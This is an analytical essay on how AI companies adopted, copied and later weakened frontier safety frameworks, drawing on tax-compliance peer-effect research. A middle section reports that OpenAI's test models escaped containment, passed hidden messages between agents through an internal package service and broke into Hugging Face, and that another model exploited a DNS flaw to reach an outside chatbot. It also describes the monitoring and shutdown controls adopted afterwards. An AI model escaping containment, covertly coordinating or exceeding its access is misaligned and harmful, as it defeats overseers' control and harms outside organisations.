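Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were all in the first group, and each scored at least 60%. Inflection, the seventh company in that group, lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

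The White House approached the leading developers first, and they had more models to test and more staff to write reports, so their results do not show that signing early made companies more careful. Some of the commitments made less sense for Adobe and Salesforce, which signed later. Wang and colleagues point out that promising to protect model weights means little for a company that mostly does not develop models. Apple also signed only five months before the study ended, compared with 17 months for the first group.

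The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. They may have learned from one another there, or the Forum may have attracted companies that were already doing more. Either way, sixteen companies made similar promises to the same government, and their public evidence of keeping them varied enormously. Some of the low scorers may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where secrecy can be sensible. The scores also don't show how much the companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include progress reports to make this clearer.

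### The breach at OpenAI

An accident inside one company can change its safety practices faster than years of summits. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities and cut the test environment off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

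The escape went through an internal service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's researchers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models wrote files to this service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and also used it to reach the internet. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

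Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was not monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was of limited help, because its rule on safeguards during development applies mainly to models at the Critical threshold, and a company can apply that rule only if it has judged the model's abilities correctly.

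A second problem arose in August, when OpenAI announced on the 7th that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a different model that it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

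By then OpenAI had gone beyond the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. New monitors would check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

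OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored, and reported "great cost and delays" from the new security measures. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from 2023, and says OpenAI denied simply reacting to the breach.

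On 20 September, a model in training found a mistake in how its environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### What OpenAI changed by November

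On 18 November OpenAI described its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust training alone to make its models behave. Models train without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out so that OpenAI can find gaps in the containment. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to 日本時事新聞, the system works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

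Containment is less useful at the second stage because the models employees use need access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors could detect misbehavior. It continues to monitor everything its frontier models do inside the company. Before public release it adds more tests, and outsiders run some of them for the most capable models. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

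The November document does not replace the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. When OpenAI released new models in November, it still rated them on the old scale, from High to Critical.

This sequence supports the individual view because OpenAI made disruptive changes soon after a specific failure of its own. Immediately after the breach, it suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI did not cite a rival's example or a legal duty as a reason in its August statement. The Danish taxpayers reacted similarly when they themselves were audited.

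But not everything in the story was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. The companies evidently shared a cause, since models at more than one of them had become good enough at hacking to escape. When OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) noted a wider push in the industry to slow down and a White House meeting the next day.

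Legal pressure also grew. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on the day the company published its November document, over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. The lawsuit came too late to explain changes that OpenAI made in July and August, though the company may well have expected legal trouble by then.

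Some internal pressures work against caution. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Next Web links the reported change to preparations for a possible stock market listing. If that is right, investors were pushing the company away from caution in the same summer that the breach gave it a reason to be more careful.

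### Copying the form without the content

Differences between frameworks do not rule out copying. A company might publish a framework because its rivals have one and then promise as little as possible in it, much as some people file a tax return every year but under-report their income. Similarly, in Myles and Naylor's tax model, the group influences whether a taxpayer evades but not how much an evader hides.

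Some of SaferAI's findings fit this description. Most frameworks cover two to four risks from the same short list, and most do not explain why the company chose those and left out others. Most also qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate". A company might write this way to look like its rivals without committing itself, but a company with cautious lawyers might do the same without ever having read a rival's framework.

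Even a strong peer effect would leave the scores widely spread. Suppose two developers' own circumstances would put their scores 10 points apart. In the linear model, each developer responds to the average of the others. That average is almost the same for both, so their scores rise or fall together and the gap hardly changes. With twelve developers and b equal to 0.5, the gap would be 9.6 points. The range from 8% to 34% is therefore compatible both with a b of zero and with a b of 0.5, which gives a social multiplier of two.

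The unused governance provisions are better evidence for the individual view, because they show that companies do not copy particular commitments even when a rival has written them out. They do not show why a company has a framework at all. Someone with the individual view could accept that rivals or governments persuaded many companies to publish frameworks, and still think that each company decides for itself how much to promise and whether to keep its word.

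OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports this smaller claim. It stopped training runs and paid for new monitoring in the summer, but in November it still had not replaced the framework it had promised to revise. A company concerned mainly with appearances would have revised its framework first and changed its practices later, if at all.

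## Can imitation be told apart from a shared cause among so few firms?

The three explanations predict different publication dates. If developers copy one another, one company publishes, its closest rivals read the document and publish their own some months later, and less direct competitors follow. If a shared cause such as a summit prompts them all, they should publish close together just before the deadline, whether or not they compete. If each developer acts for its own reasons, its date should depend on internal events such as the launch of a more capable model, and the dates should show no pattern across companies.

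### When each developer first published

| Developer | First published | Basis for the date | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Announcement | At the summit |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Document | At the summit |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Announcement | At the summit, as Google |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Announcement and document | At the summit |
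| Magic | By August 2024 | METR's mention of it | Later |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Catalogue of AI policies | At the summit |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Press release | At the summit |
| Amazon | February 2025, probably by the 9th | File name | At the summit |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Document | At the summit |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Announcement | At the summit |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | File name | At the summit |
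| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | METR's list | Later |
| Shanghai AI Lab | By October 2025 | GovAI's list | No |

Some of these dates are rough. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, already had a policy when METR first compared frameworks in August 2024. Microsoft's document gives only a month, but Microsoft says elsewhere that it announced the framework during the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February. The file name of xAI's draft contains the date 20 February, yet an entry that METR dated 8 February already lists xAI, possibly because METR added the name later. Naver's English page is dated 7 August 2024, and using that date would place the company almost two months too late.

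METR counts twelve frameworks and GovAI counts thirteen because METR lists only companies, while GovAI also includes Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. Adding IBM and Samsung, which both published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, would bring the count to fifteen. But according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. Neither list includes the safety policies that six companies published for the British government in October 2023. Counting those as frameworks would move several adoption dates to the weeks before a different summit.

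### The rush before Paris

If the Paris deadline in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had no effect on timing, adoptions should have been spread fairly evenly between the two summits.

At least seven developers published safety frameworks in the 266 days from 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments, to 11 February 2025, when the Paris summit ended. That count assumes Magic published after Seoul, as its place in METR's list suggests. Naver and Magic published in the first few months. Then at least five months passed without a known adoption, until Meta (2025) published on 3 February, G42 (2025) on 6 February and Cohere (2025) on 11 February. Amazon and Microsoft published in the same nine days.

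So five of the seven adoptions fell in the last month. That month, from 12 January, made up 31 of the 266 days, so a developer choosing its date at random would have had a chance of p = 31/266, or about 12%, of landing in it. The chance that at least five out of seven would do so is:

21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ ≈ 0.00037

There are 21 ways to pick which five developers publish in the last month, and 7 ways to pick six. The result is about 1 in 2,700.

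The uncertain dates do not change the conclusion much. Without Amazon and Microsoft, three of five adoptions fall in the last month, which has a chance of about 1 in 76. If those two are included and xAI and NVIDIA also published by 11 February, seven of nine adoptions fall in that month, which has a chance of about 1 in 118,000.

The calculation assumes that every day was equally likely and that developers chose their dates independently. A very low probability suggests that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which. The first would be false if the deadline drew developers towards February, and the second if developers hurried because they saw others hurrying.

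A slow chain of copying also fits the timing badly. If a developer becomes more likely to publish as more of its rivals do, the pressure on the remaining companies should have stayed the same from the end of August to 2 February, when no new company published. Constant pressure cannot explain why no company published for five months and then five did within nine days. The February adopters also did not have time to write their frameworks after reading Meta's. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* acknowledges feedback that METR gave during drafting, which would be hard to fit into a few days.

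The order in which firms adopted frameworks also doesn't fit the copying view well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind came second and third, as one would expect if Anthropic's closest rivals were copying it. But a Korean internet company and a small start-up came next, about six months or more before Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Other signs of the deadline

Developers that already had frameworks, and so didn't need to catch up with rivals that had one, also published documents that week. Google DeepMind released the second version of its framework on 4 February (*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Three days later, OpenAI (2025) released a report, expressly for the Paris summit, on its progress since the earlier summits. Anthropic fits the pattern less well, because METR's version history lists revisions to its framework in October 2024 and March 2025 but none in between.

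Several late adopters gave the deadline as a reason. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the company's framework as in line with its Seoul commitment, and G42 and Cohere also mention the commitments. Meta's and Cohere's announcements do not mention a rival's framework, but this is only mild evidence against copying, since a company would rather be seen keeping a promise than following a competitor.

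Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These were mostly revisions by companies that already had frameworks, so they are better evidence of how laws affect the content of frameworks than of why companies first write one.

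Even Google DeepMind's first framework, one of the better cases for copying, appeared four days before the Seoul summit. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post about the release, expressed hope that the company had rushed to publish in time for the summit and would release a stronger version later. But the framework also cites Anthropic's policy in its first footnote, so Google DeepMind may have taken the idea from Anthropic and timed the release for the summit.

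### When a deadline and a rival's example work together

A deadline can determine when people act without being the reason they act. Many Americans file their tax returns shortly before the April deadline. Some file because they fear a penalty, some out of duty and some because everyone they know does, but their filing dates would look much the same in each case.

The February adoptions could likewise include a peer effect. Each signatory had publicly promised to publish before Paris, which gave the others a reason to expect that it would. A company could then publish to avoid arriving as the only large developer without a framework. It could do so before seeing its rivals' documents, because it would be responding to what it expected them to do.

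Suppose the deadline alone would have led two of the five February adopters to publish, and the other three published because they expected those two to. The social multiplier would be 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. If the deadline alone would have led all five to publish, the multiplier would be 1, even though the publication dates would be the same.

Public comparison probably strengthened any such effect. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions a tracker of the Seoul commitments that a civil-society group released after the deadline. Such a list makes it more embarrassing for a firm to lack a framework when the other firms listed have one.

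The dates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that developers published at unrelated times for unrelated reasons, but they do not show that the deadline alone was enough to make them publish.

The timing and content of a framework need separate explanations. Cohere published its framework on the last day of the summit, probably because of the deadline. But the company's own business explains much of the text. Cohere wrote that it was not focused on "speculative risks" and built the framework around the security needs of business customers.

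### One group that hears the same news

The reflection problem, the difficulty of telling from group data whether members influence each other or are merely alike, is especially severe here because the developers form a single group. On 1 February 2025, five of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had a framework. The other fifteen could all see those five frameworks, and seven of the fifteen had published their own by March.

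If every developer watches every other, their rivals' behaviour cannot explain why some published a safety framework and others did not. Amazon and Mistral, for instance, faced the same number of adopters, but only Amazon published one. In the linear model, b times the average of the others had the same value for all fifteen developers, so a researcher could not separate it from a, which is also the same for every developer.

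Following the companies over time does little to separate imitation from a shared cause. The number of adopters rises from month to month, but so do model capabilities, government pressure and press attention. News also reaches all the companies at almost the same time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a company that tightened its safeguards in August might have been responding to OpenAI's new precautions, or to the discovery that its own models could do the same.

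Developers may watch some peers more closely than others, though, which would help somewhat in telling imitation from a shared cause. In early 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If members respond mainly to other members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were under unusual pressure on 1 February, because three of the five other members had already published safety frameworks. Cohere was outside the Forum, and only five of the nineteen other signatories had published by then.

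All six Forum members eventually had a framework, compared with six of the fourteen other signatories. Members' influence on one another could explain this difference, but so could the fact that they were among the richest developers and the ones governments watched most closely. The timing doesn't strengthen the case for influence, because two nonmembers, Cohere and G42, published in the same nine days as members, and two others, Naver and Magic, had published months earlier.

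### Why the tax designs do not carry over

The Austrian researchers could measure spillovers because the agency sent private letters at random and the households lived in thousands of separate networks. Even if a letter affected one street, there were other streets where nobody had heard of it.

A regulator could try to copy this by drawing lots and inspecting six of twelve AI developers. The other six would soon read about the inspections. If they then improved their safeguards, nobody could tell how much of the improvement was due to the news, because there would be no similar developers left that had not heard it. Keeping the inspections secret would solve that problem but remove the influence the regulator wanted to measure.

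The small number of firms would be an obstacle even if the news could be kept from spreading. One extra threatening letter raised the chance of registration in a small Austrian network by 7 percentage points. In a group of six developers, a single company's decision changes the adoption rate by 17 points, so a 7-point effect would be too small to detect.

Galbiati and Zanella's comparison of variances can be done without an experiment, but it requires averages from many groups, and developers treated as a single group have only one average. Dividing the thirteen developers by country gives one group of nine American organisations, counting Google DeepMind with its parent company, and four groups of one, from Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and China.

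Even five groups of equal size would be far too few. If a researcher knew exactly how much the groups' averages should vary by chance, and those averages were normally distributed, an estimated multiplier of 3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 8.6. The researcher also couldn't attribute all of the extra variation to peer effects, because countries have different laws.

### What researchers could do instead

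One option is to compare companies that signed at Seoul with companies that did not. Of the sixteen original signatories, thirteen had no framework at the time, and seven of those later published one. That is a better record than that of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, but companies chose whether to sign, so signing may not explain the difference. Magic had a policy months before the UK government updated its list of signatories in February 2025, so its framework probably came before its promise.

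Comparing developers within one country is fairer because they face more similar laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by November 2025. Of three prominent Chinese developers that did not sign, only Shanghai AI Lab had. Signing made no visible difference, but the sample is only six developers, and Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute, which has less commercial reason than a company to hold back.

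Laws that apply only above a cut-off offer another test. Suppose California's law leads a company just above its $500 million revenue threshold to hire outside auditors, and a company with $400 million in revenue then does the same. The smaller company had no duty under the law, much like the Austrian evaders who received no letter but lived near someone who did. Its decision to hire auditors could be a peer effect.

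A developer below the Californian line that publishes a framework might be preparing to cross the line next year, or obeying the European law, which has a lower cut-off for computing power, rather than imitating other developers. There are also few developers near the Californian line, and most of those above it had frameworks before the law existed. The test would work better for a new requirement that few companies had already met, such as an outside audit, than for publishing a framework.

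Researchers can also look for passages that reappear in later documents. Naver announced in June 2024 that it would assess its most capable systems every three months and add an extra evaluation if a system's capabilities grew more than sixfold. Google DeepMind had used the same two numbers a month earlier, but its sixfold increase was in effective compute. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Engineers can calculate a sixfold increase in compute, but it is unclear what a sixfold increase in capability would mean, so Naver may have borrowed the number and applied it to a different quantity.

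This is some of the best evidence that one developer's text influenced another's. Naver had signed the Seoul summit commitments only four weeks before it published its framework, which might otherwise look like a product of the summit alone. The summit may explain why Naver published then, and Google DeepMind's framework may explain what it wrote. However, the exact route remains uncertain, because Anthropic also used a three-month interval and a sixfold safety margin, and METR had advised on such policies.

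Broader similarities are less useful. In March 2025, METR checked whether nine elements shared by the first three frameworks also appeared in the next nine frameworks. The Seoul text asks for eight of these elements in some form, including risk thresholds, protection of model weights and stopping development if safeguards fall short. A company could have taken those eight from the Seoul text or from the earlier frameworks.

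The exception is a commitment to elicitation, or testing a model to bring out its full abilities. It appears in the first three frameworks but not in the Seoul text, and only four of the nine later frameworks include it. On average, each of the other eight elements appears in 6.6 of the nine. This slightly supports the idea that later adopters worked from the Seoul text, but a commitment to halt development, which is in the Seoul text, also appears in only four of the later frameworks.

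Shared advisers can make companies' frameworks similar even if the companies don't copy each other. The Frontier Model Forum also invites researchers to help refine and harmonise how companies put their frameworks into practice. An unusual phrase or number is therefore most useful as evidence of imitation if it first appears in one company's framework and no adviser had used it before.

Internal documents and testimony would come closest to answering the question, because they could show when a company started writing its framework and who asked for it. A little of this is already public. On 26 October 2023, in its submission to the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework in development, so it had begun work no later than 37 days after Anthropic published its policy. But OpenAI disclosed this in reply to a government request, and it may have started before Anthropic published.

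Companies' accounts of their own motives call for more caution. Anthropic says in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it published its policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. If so, even the first adoption was partly an attempt to influence rivals. But Anthropic wrote this for a government audience after publishing the policy.

Dated drafts and emails are harder to change after the fact. Lawsuits sometimes make them public, although lawyers choose what to look for and companies withhold what they can. A draft of Amazon's framework from before May 2024 would be evidence that something other than the Seoul deadline led Amazon to write one. An email from an Amazon executive asking why Google had a framework and Amazon did not would be direct evidence of imitation.

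## Does weakening spread more easily than adoption?

Developers can also weaken or abandon their safety frameworks, which offers a second way to test whether they copy each other. No summit set a deadline for weakening a framework, and no law required it. If developers weakened theirs one after another, imitation would be a more likely explanation than it was for the rush to adopt frameworks before the Paris summit. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes some safeguards depend on what other developers do.

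### Competitor clauses

Anthropic had a narrow competitor clause from the start. In September 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. It would consult governments first.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader. According to GovAI, the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

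In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a statement to its safety framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field ...". It removed that statement in September 2025, but it can still relax the security of a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, allows it to "adjust accordingly" if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself stricter conditions than Anthropic had. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

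Meta, Microsoft and Amazon refer to other companies' models less directly. Meta, for example, puts a model in its critical category only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might not qualify.

The order is consistent with copying, since Anthropic came first, Google DeepMind followed four months later and OpenAI two months after that. OpenAI's clause also resembles Anthropic's, because both allow the developer to lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without similar ones, provided the developer admits doing so. Google DeepMind's original sentence is less similar, because it concerns whether the whole field adopts the same protocols.

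But OpenAI could have taken its clause from elsewhere. METR had suggested in September 2023 that developers leave themselves this kind of flexibility. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies, recommended "escape clauses" again in a September 2024 essay, a month before Anthropic broadened its own. OpenAI's lawyers could also have thought of the clause themselves as competition grew. Governments are a less likely source, since the Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

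### What a developer would have to show

GovAI argues that a developer can justify lowering its safeguards only if it shows that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A company could easily mistake a careful rival for a careless one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model may not detect them all.

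Whether the total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. If one chatbot already helps terrorists to make a weapon, a second could still add to the risk, because the terrorists may not know about the first one, may find it hard to use, or may get more from using both. Harm to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed. If each unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is almost 2%, even if they do not help each other.

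According to GovAI, competitor clauses could erode standards suddenly or gradually. A single company might drop its safeguards and give several others a reason to drop theirs at once. Or each company might accept an increase in risk that looks too small to matter. If six developers each raised the total risk by 2%, it would rise by about 13%, and after four such rounds it would be about 61% higher.

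OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival should slow the spread of weakening. If every developer made the same promise, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use its clause to lower them, and the others could not fall below it. But the promise works only if developers judge one another's safeguards correctly. Suppose two firms both have safeguards worth 80 points, and each underestimates the other's by 10 because some are hidden. The first sees 70 and drops to 71. The second then sees 61 and drops to 62, and so on, with each firm believing at every step that it is the safer one.

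### Anthropic's third version

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It dropped the company's commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers whose models could greatly speed up AI research have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, from stealing the models. Its old policy treated roughly this kind of security as Anthropic's own obligation. The company itself now promises to research stronger security, keep detailed logs of its AI development, and improve its tests of its models' behaviour and of its safeguards.

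Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic was preparing for what it expected its rivals to do, and did not claim that they had already done it.

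The new policy makes three promises about competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could achieve in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay its own models until it does.
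- It will try to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost, as mentioned earlier, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and said it would publicly grade itself against those goals. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

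### Starting high and starting low

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy also changes its default safeguards for future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors' were weaker. It now starts with weaker ones and will add stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose two firms are choosing safeguards for their next models. A firm that starts high uses strong safeguards unless it sees the other using weak ones. A firm that starts low uses weak safeguards unless it sees the other using strong ones. Once the firms can see each other, each copies the other under either rule, but the starting point still affects where they end up.

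| Firm A starts | Firm B starts | Who reacts first | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Neither needs to | Both high |
| High | Low | A | Both low |
| High | Low | B | Both high |
| Low | Low | Neither needs to | Both low |

If one firm starts with strong safeguards and the other with weak ones, the result depends on which reacts first. A developer can switch off a filter in a day, but may need years to build security against foreign intelligence services. The firm with strong safeguards could probably lower them long before the other could raise its own, so both would end up with weak ones.

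Even two firms that both start with high safeguards can end up with low ones. If B drops its safeguards for three months to rescue a late product, and A follows before B restores them, neither firm has a reason to go back under either rule.

Uncertainty tends to keep firms where they started. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, so uncertainty about a rival favoured keeping them. Now it needs strong evidence about all its relevant competitors before it has to match them. If there were four such competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would provide it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

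There are therefore good theoretical reasons to expect weakening to spread more easily than strengthening, and in some tax experiments bad examples had more effect than good ones. But "low" in this example still includes some safeguards, since Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version. He argues that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards, give legislators something to build on, and help people agree about the risks. He wishes the original had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause alone.

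Karnofsky's most practical objection is that some of the old requirements were impossible to meet in time. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic's old policy got many departments to cooperate on classifiers against bioweapons, and he doubts they would have done so without it.

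He also thinks that the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But the evidence can be unclear enough for such pressure to influence the conclusion. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its stronger bioweapon safeguards, it had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was either low or high.

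Karnofsky doubts that other companies would follow if Anthropic paused. He thinks some close competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would merely look alarmist in the current political climate. He does not rule out a future pause, but does not want the company to commit to one in advance. He would also rather regulators knew that companies will not stop alone, since this shows that governments cannot leave the matter to companies.

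This differs from Anthropic's account of how frameworks spread, in which its rivals followed its example within months. Both claims could be true, because a framework is easy to publish, while a company that pauses for a long time could lose its place in the market. In the theoretical race described earlier, rivals slowed down when one laboratory held back, but not by as much. Anthropic never made a long pause under its old policy, so nobody knows how its actual rivals would have responded.

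### The critics

Many critics are angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, had publicly scolded a sceptic for doubting this and called the conditions for a pause "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

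Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that this impression helped Anthropic dismiss objections, recruit people worried about AI, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agrees. He says that the original text and many employees, including himself, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have, and that this was poor judgement. He disputes that the commitments made regulation less likely.

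Other critics see this as part of a pattern. Some say Anthropic staff had assured them that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, says he cannot recall an AI company keeping a promise to do something safe and expensive later, apart from one decision by Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should describe its new promises as intentions, not commitments.

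Mowshowitz also fears that by endorsing the logic of a race, Anthropic has made other companies less willing to make sacrifices and has given itself an excuse to continue however dangerous its models become. A commenter he quotes adds that public support for a pause depends partly on what AI companies tell people, so Anthropic can't treat the lack of support as outside its control. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They say it could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

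Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but believes the company should still answer for breaking its word. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's only alternatives were to keep the pledge and fall behind, or to keep it and use the competitor clause to go ahead anyway, and they prefer the open change to either. They were less concerned than others about losing the pledge, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the competitor clause had always made the pledge conditional.

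The critics have the better case about what Anthropic led people to believe, since Karnofsky and Thomas concede much of it. Karnofsky's point about impossible targets is also strong, because a company that expects to miss a safety target has a reason to misjudge whether the target applies. But this is a better argument for setting better targets than for giving up every promise to pause.

### What other developers did next

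By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

This sounds like a cascade, in which one company's retreat sets off the next, but the dates give it only limited support.

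| Developer | Framework assessed in July 2026 | Date | Time from Anthropic's third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Ten months before |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | Six weeks after |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Seven weeks after |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Nine weeks after |

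OpenAI made its change ten months before Anthropic's third version, so it cannot have been following that version. It could have been following the broader clause that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. If so, the weakening began well before the pause commitment disappeared, and each company may have influenced the other, since Anthropic's leaders could read OpenAI's clause before they rewrote their own policy.

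The Institute does not say which version of Google DeepMind's framework voided the earlier pause commitments. The company had revised the framework twice before February 2026. The first revision already made its protocols depend on other organisations, so at least part of its retreat came before that date.

Meta's case fits the cascade best, but the Institute does not date Meta's retreat from pausing either. Six weeks is also a short time to read a rival's policy, decide to follow it and finish a long document. Meta's new framework covers loss of human control and whistleblower protection, which suggests the company had been working on it for some time. American and European legal deadlines could also explain why several developers revised their frameworks that spring.

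Anthropic did not reverse its change in the later versions that the Institute assessed. Version 3.2 still separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and the Institute urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its own revised framework, still unpublished in November, may add a new condition for continuing its work.

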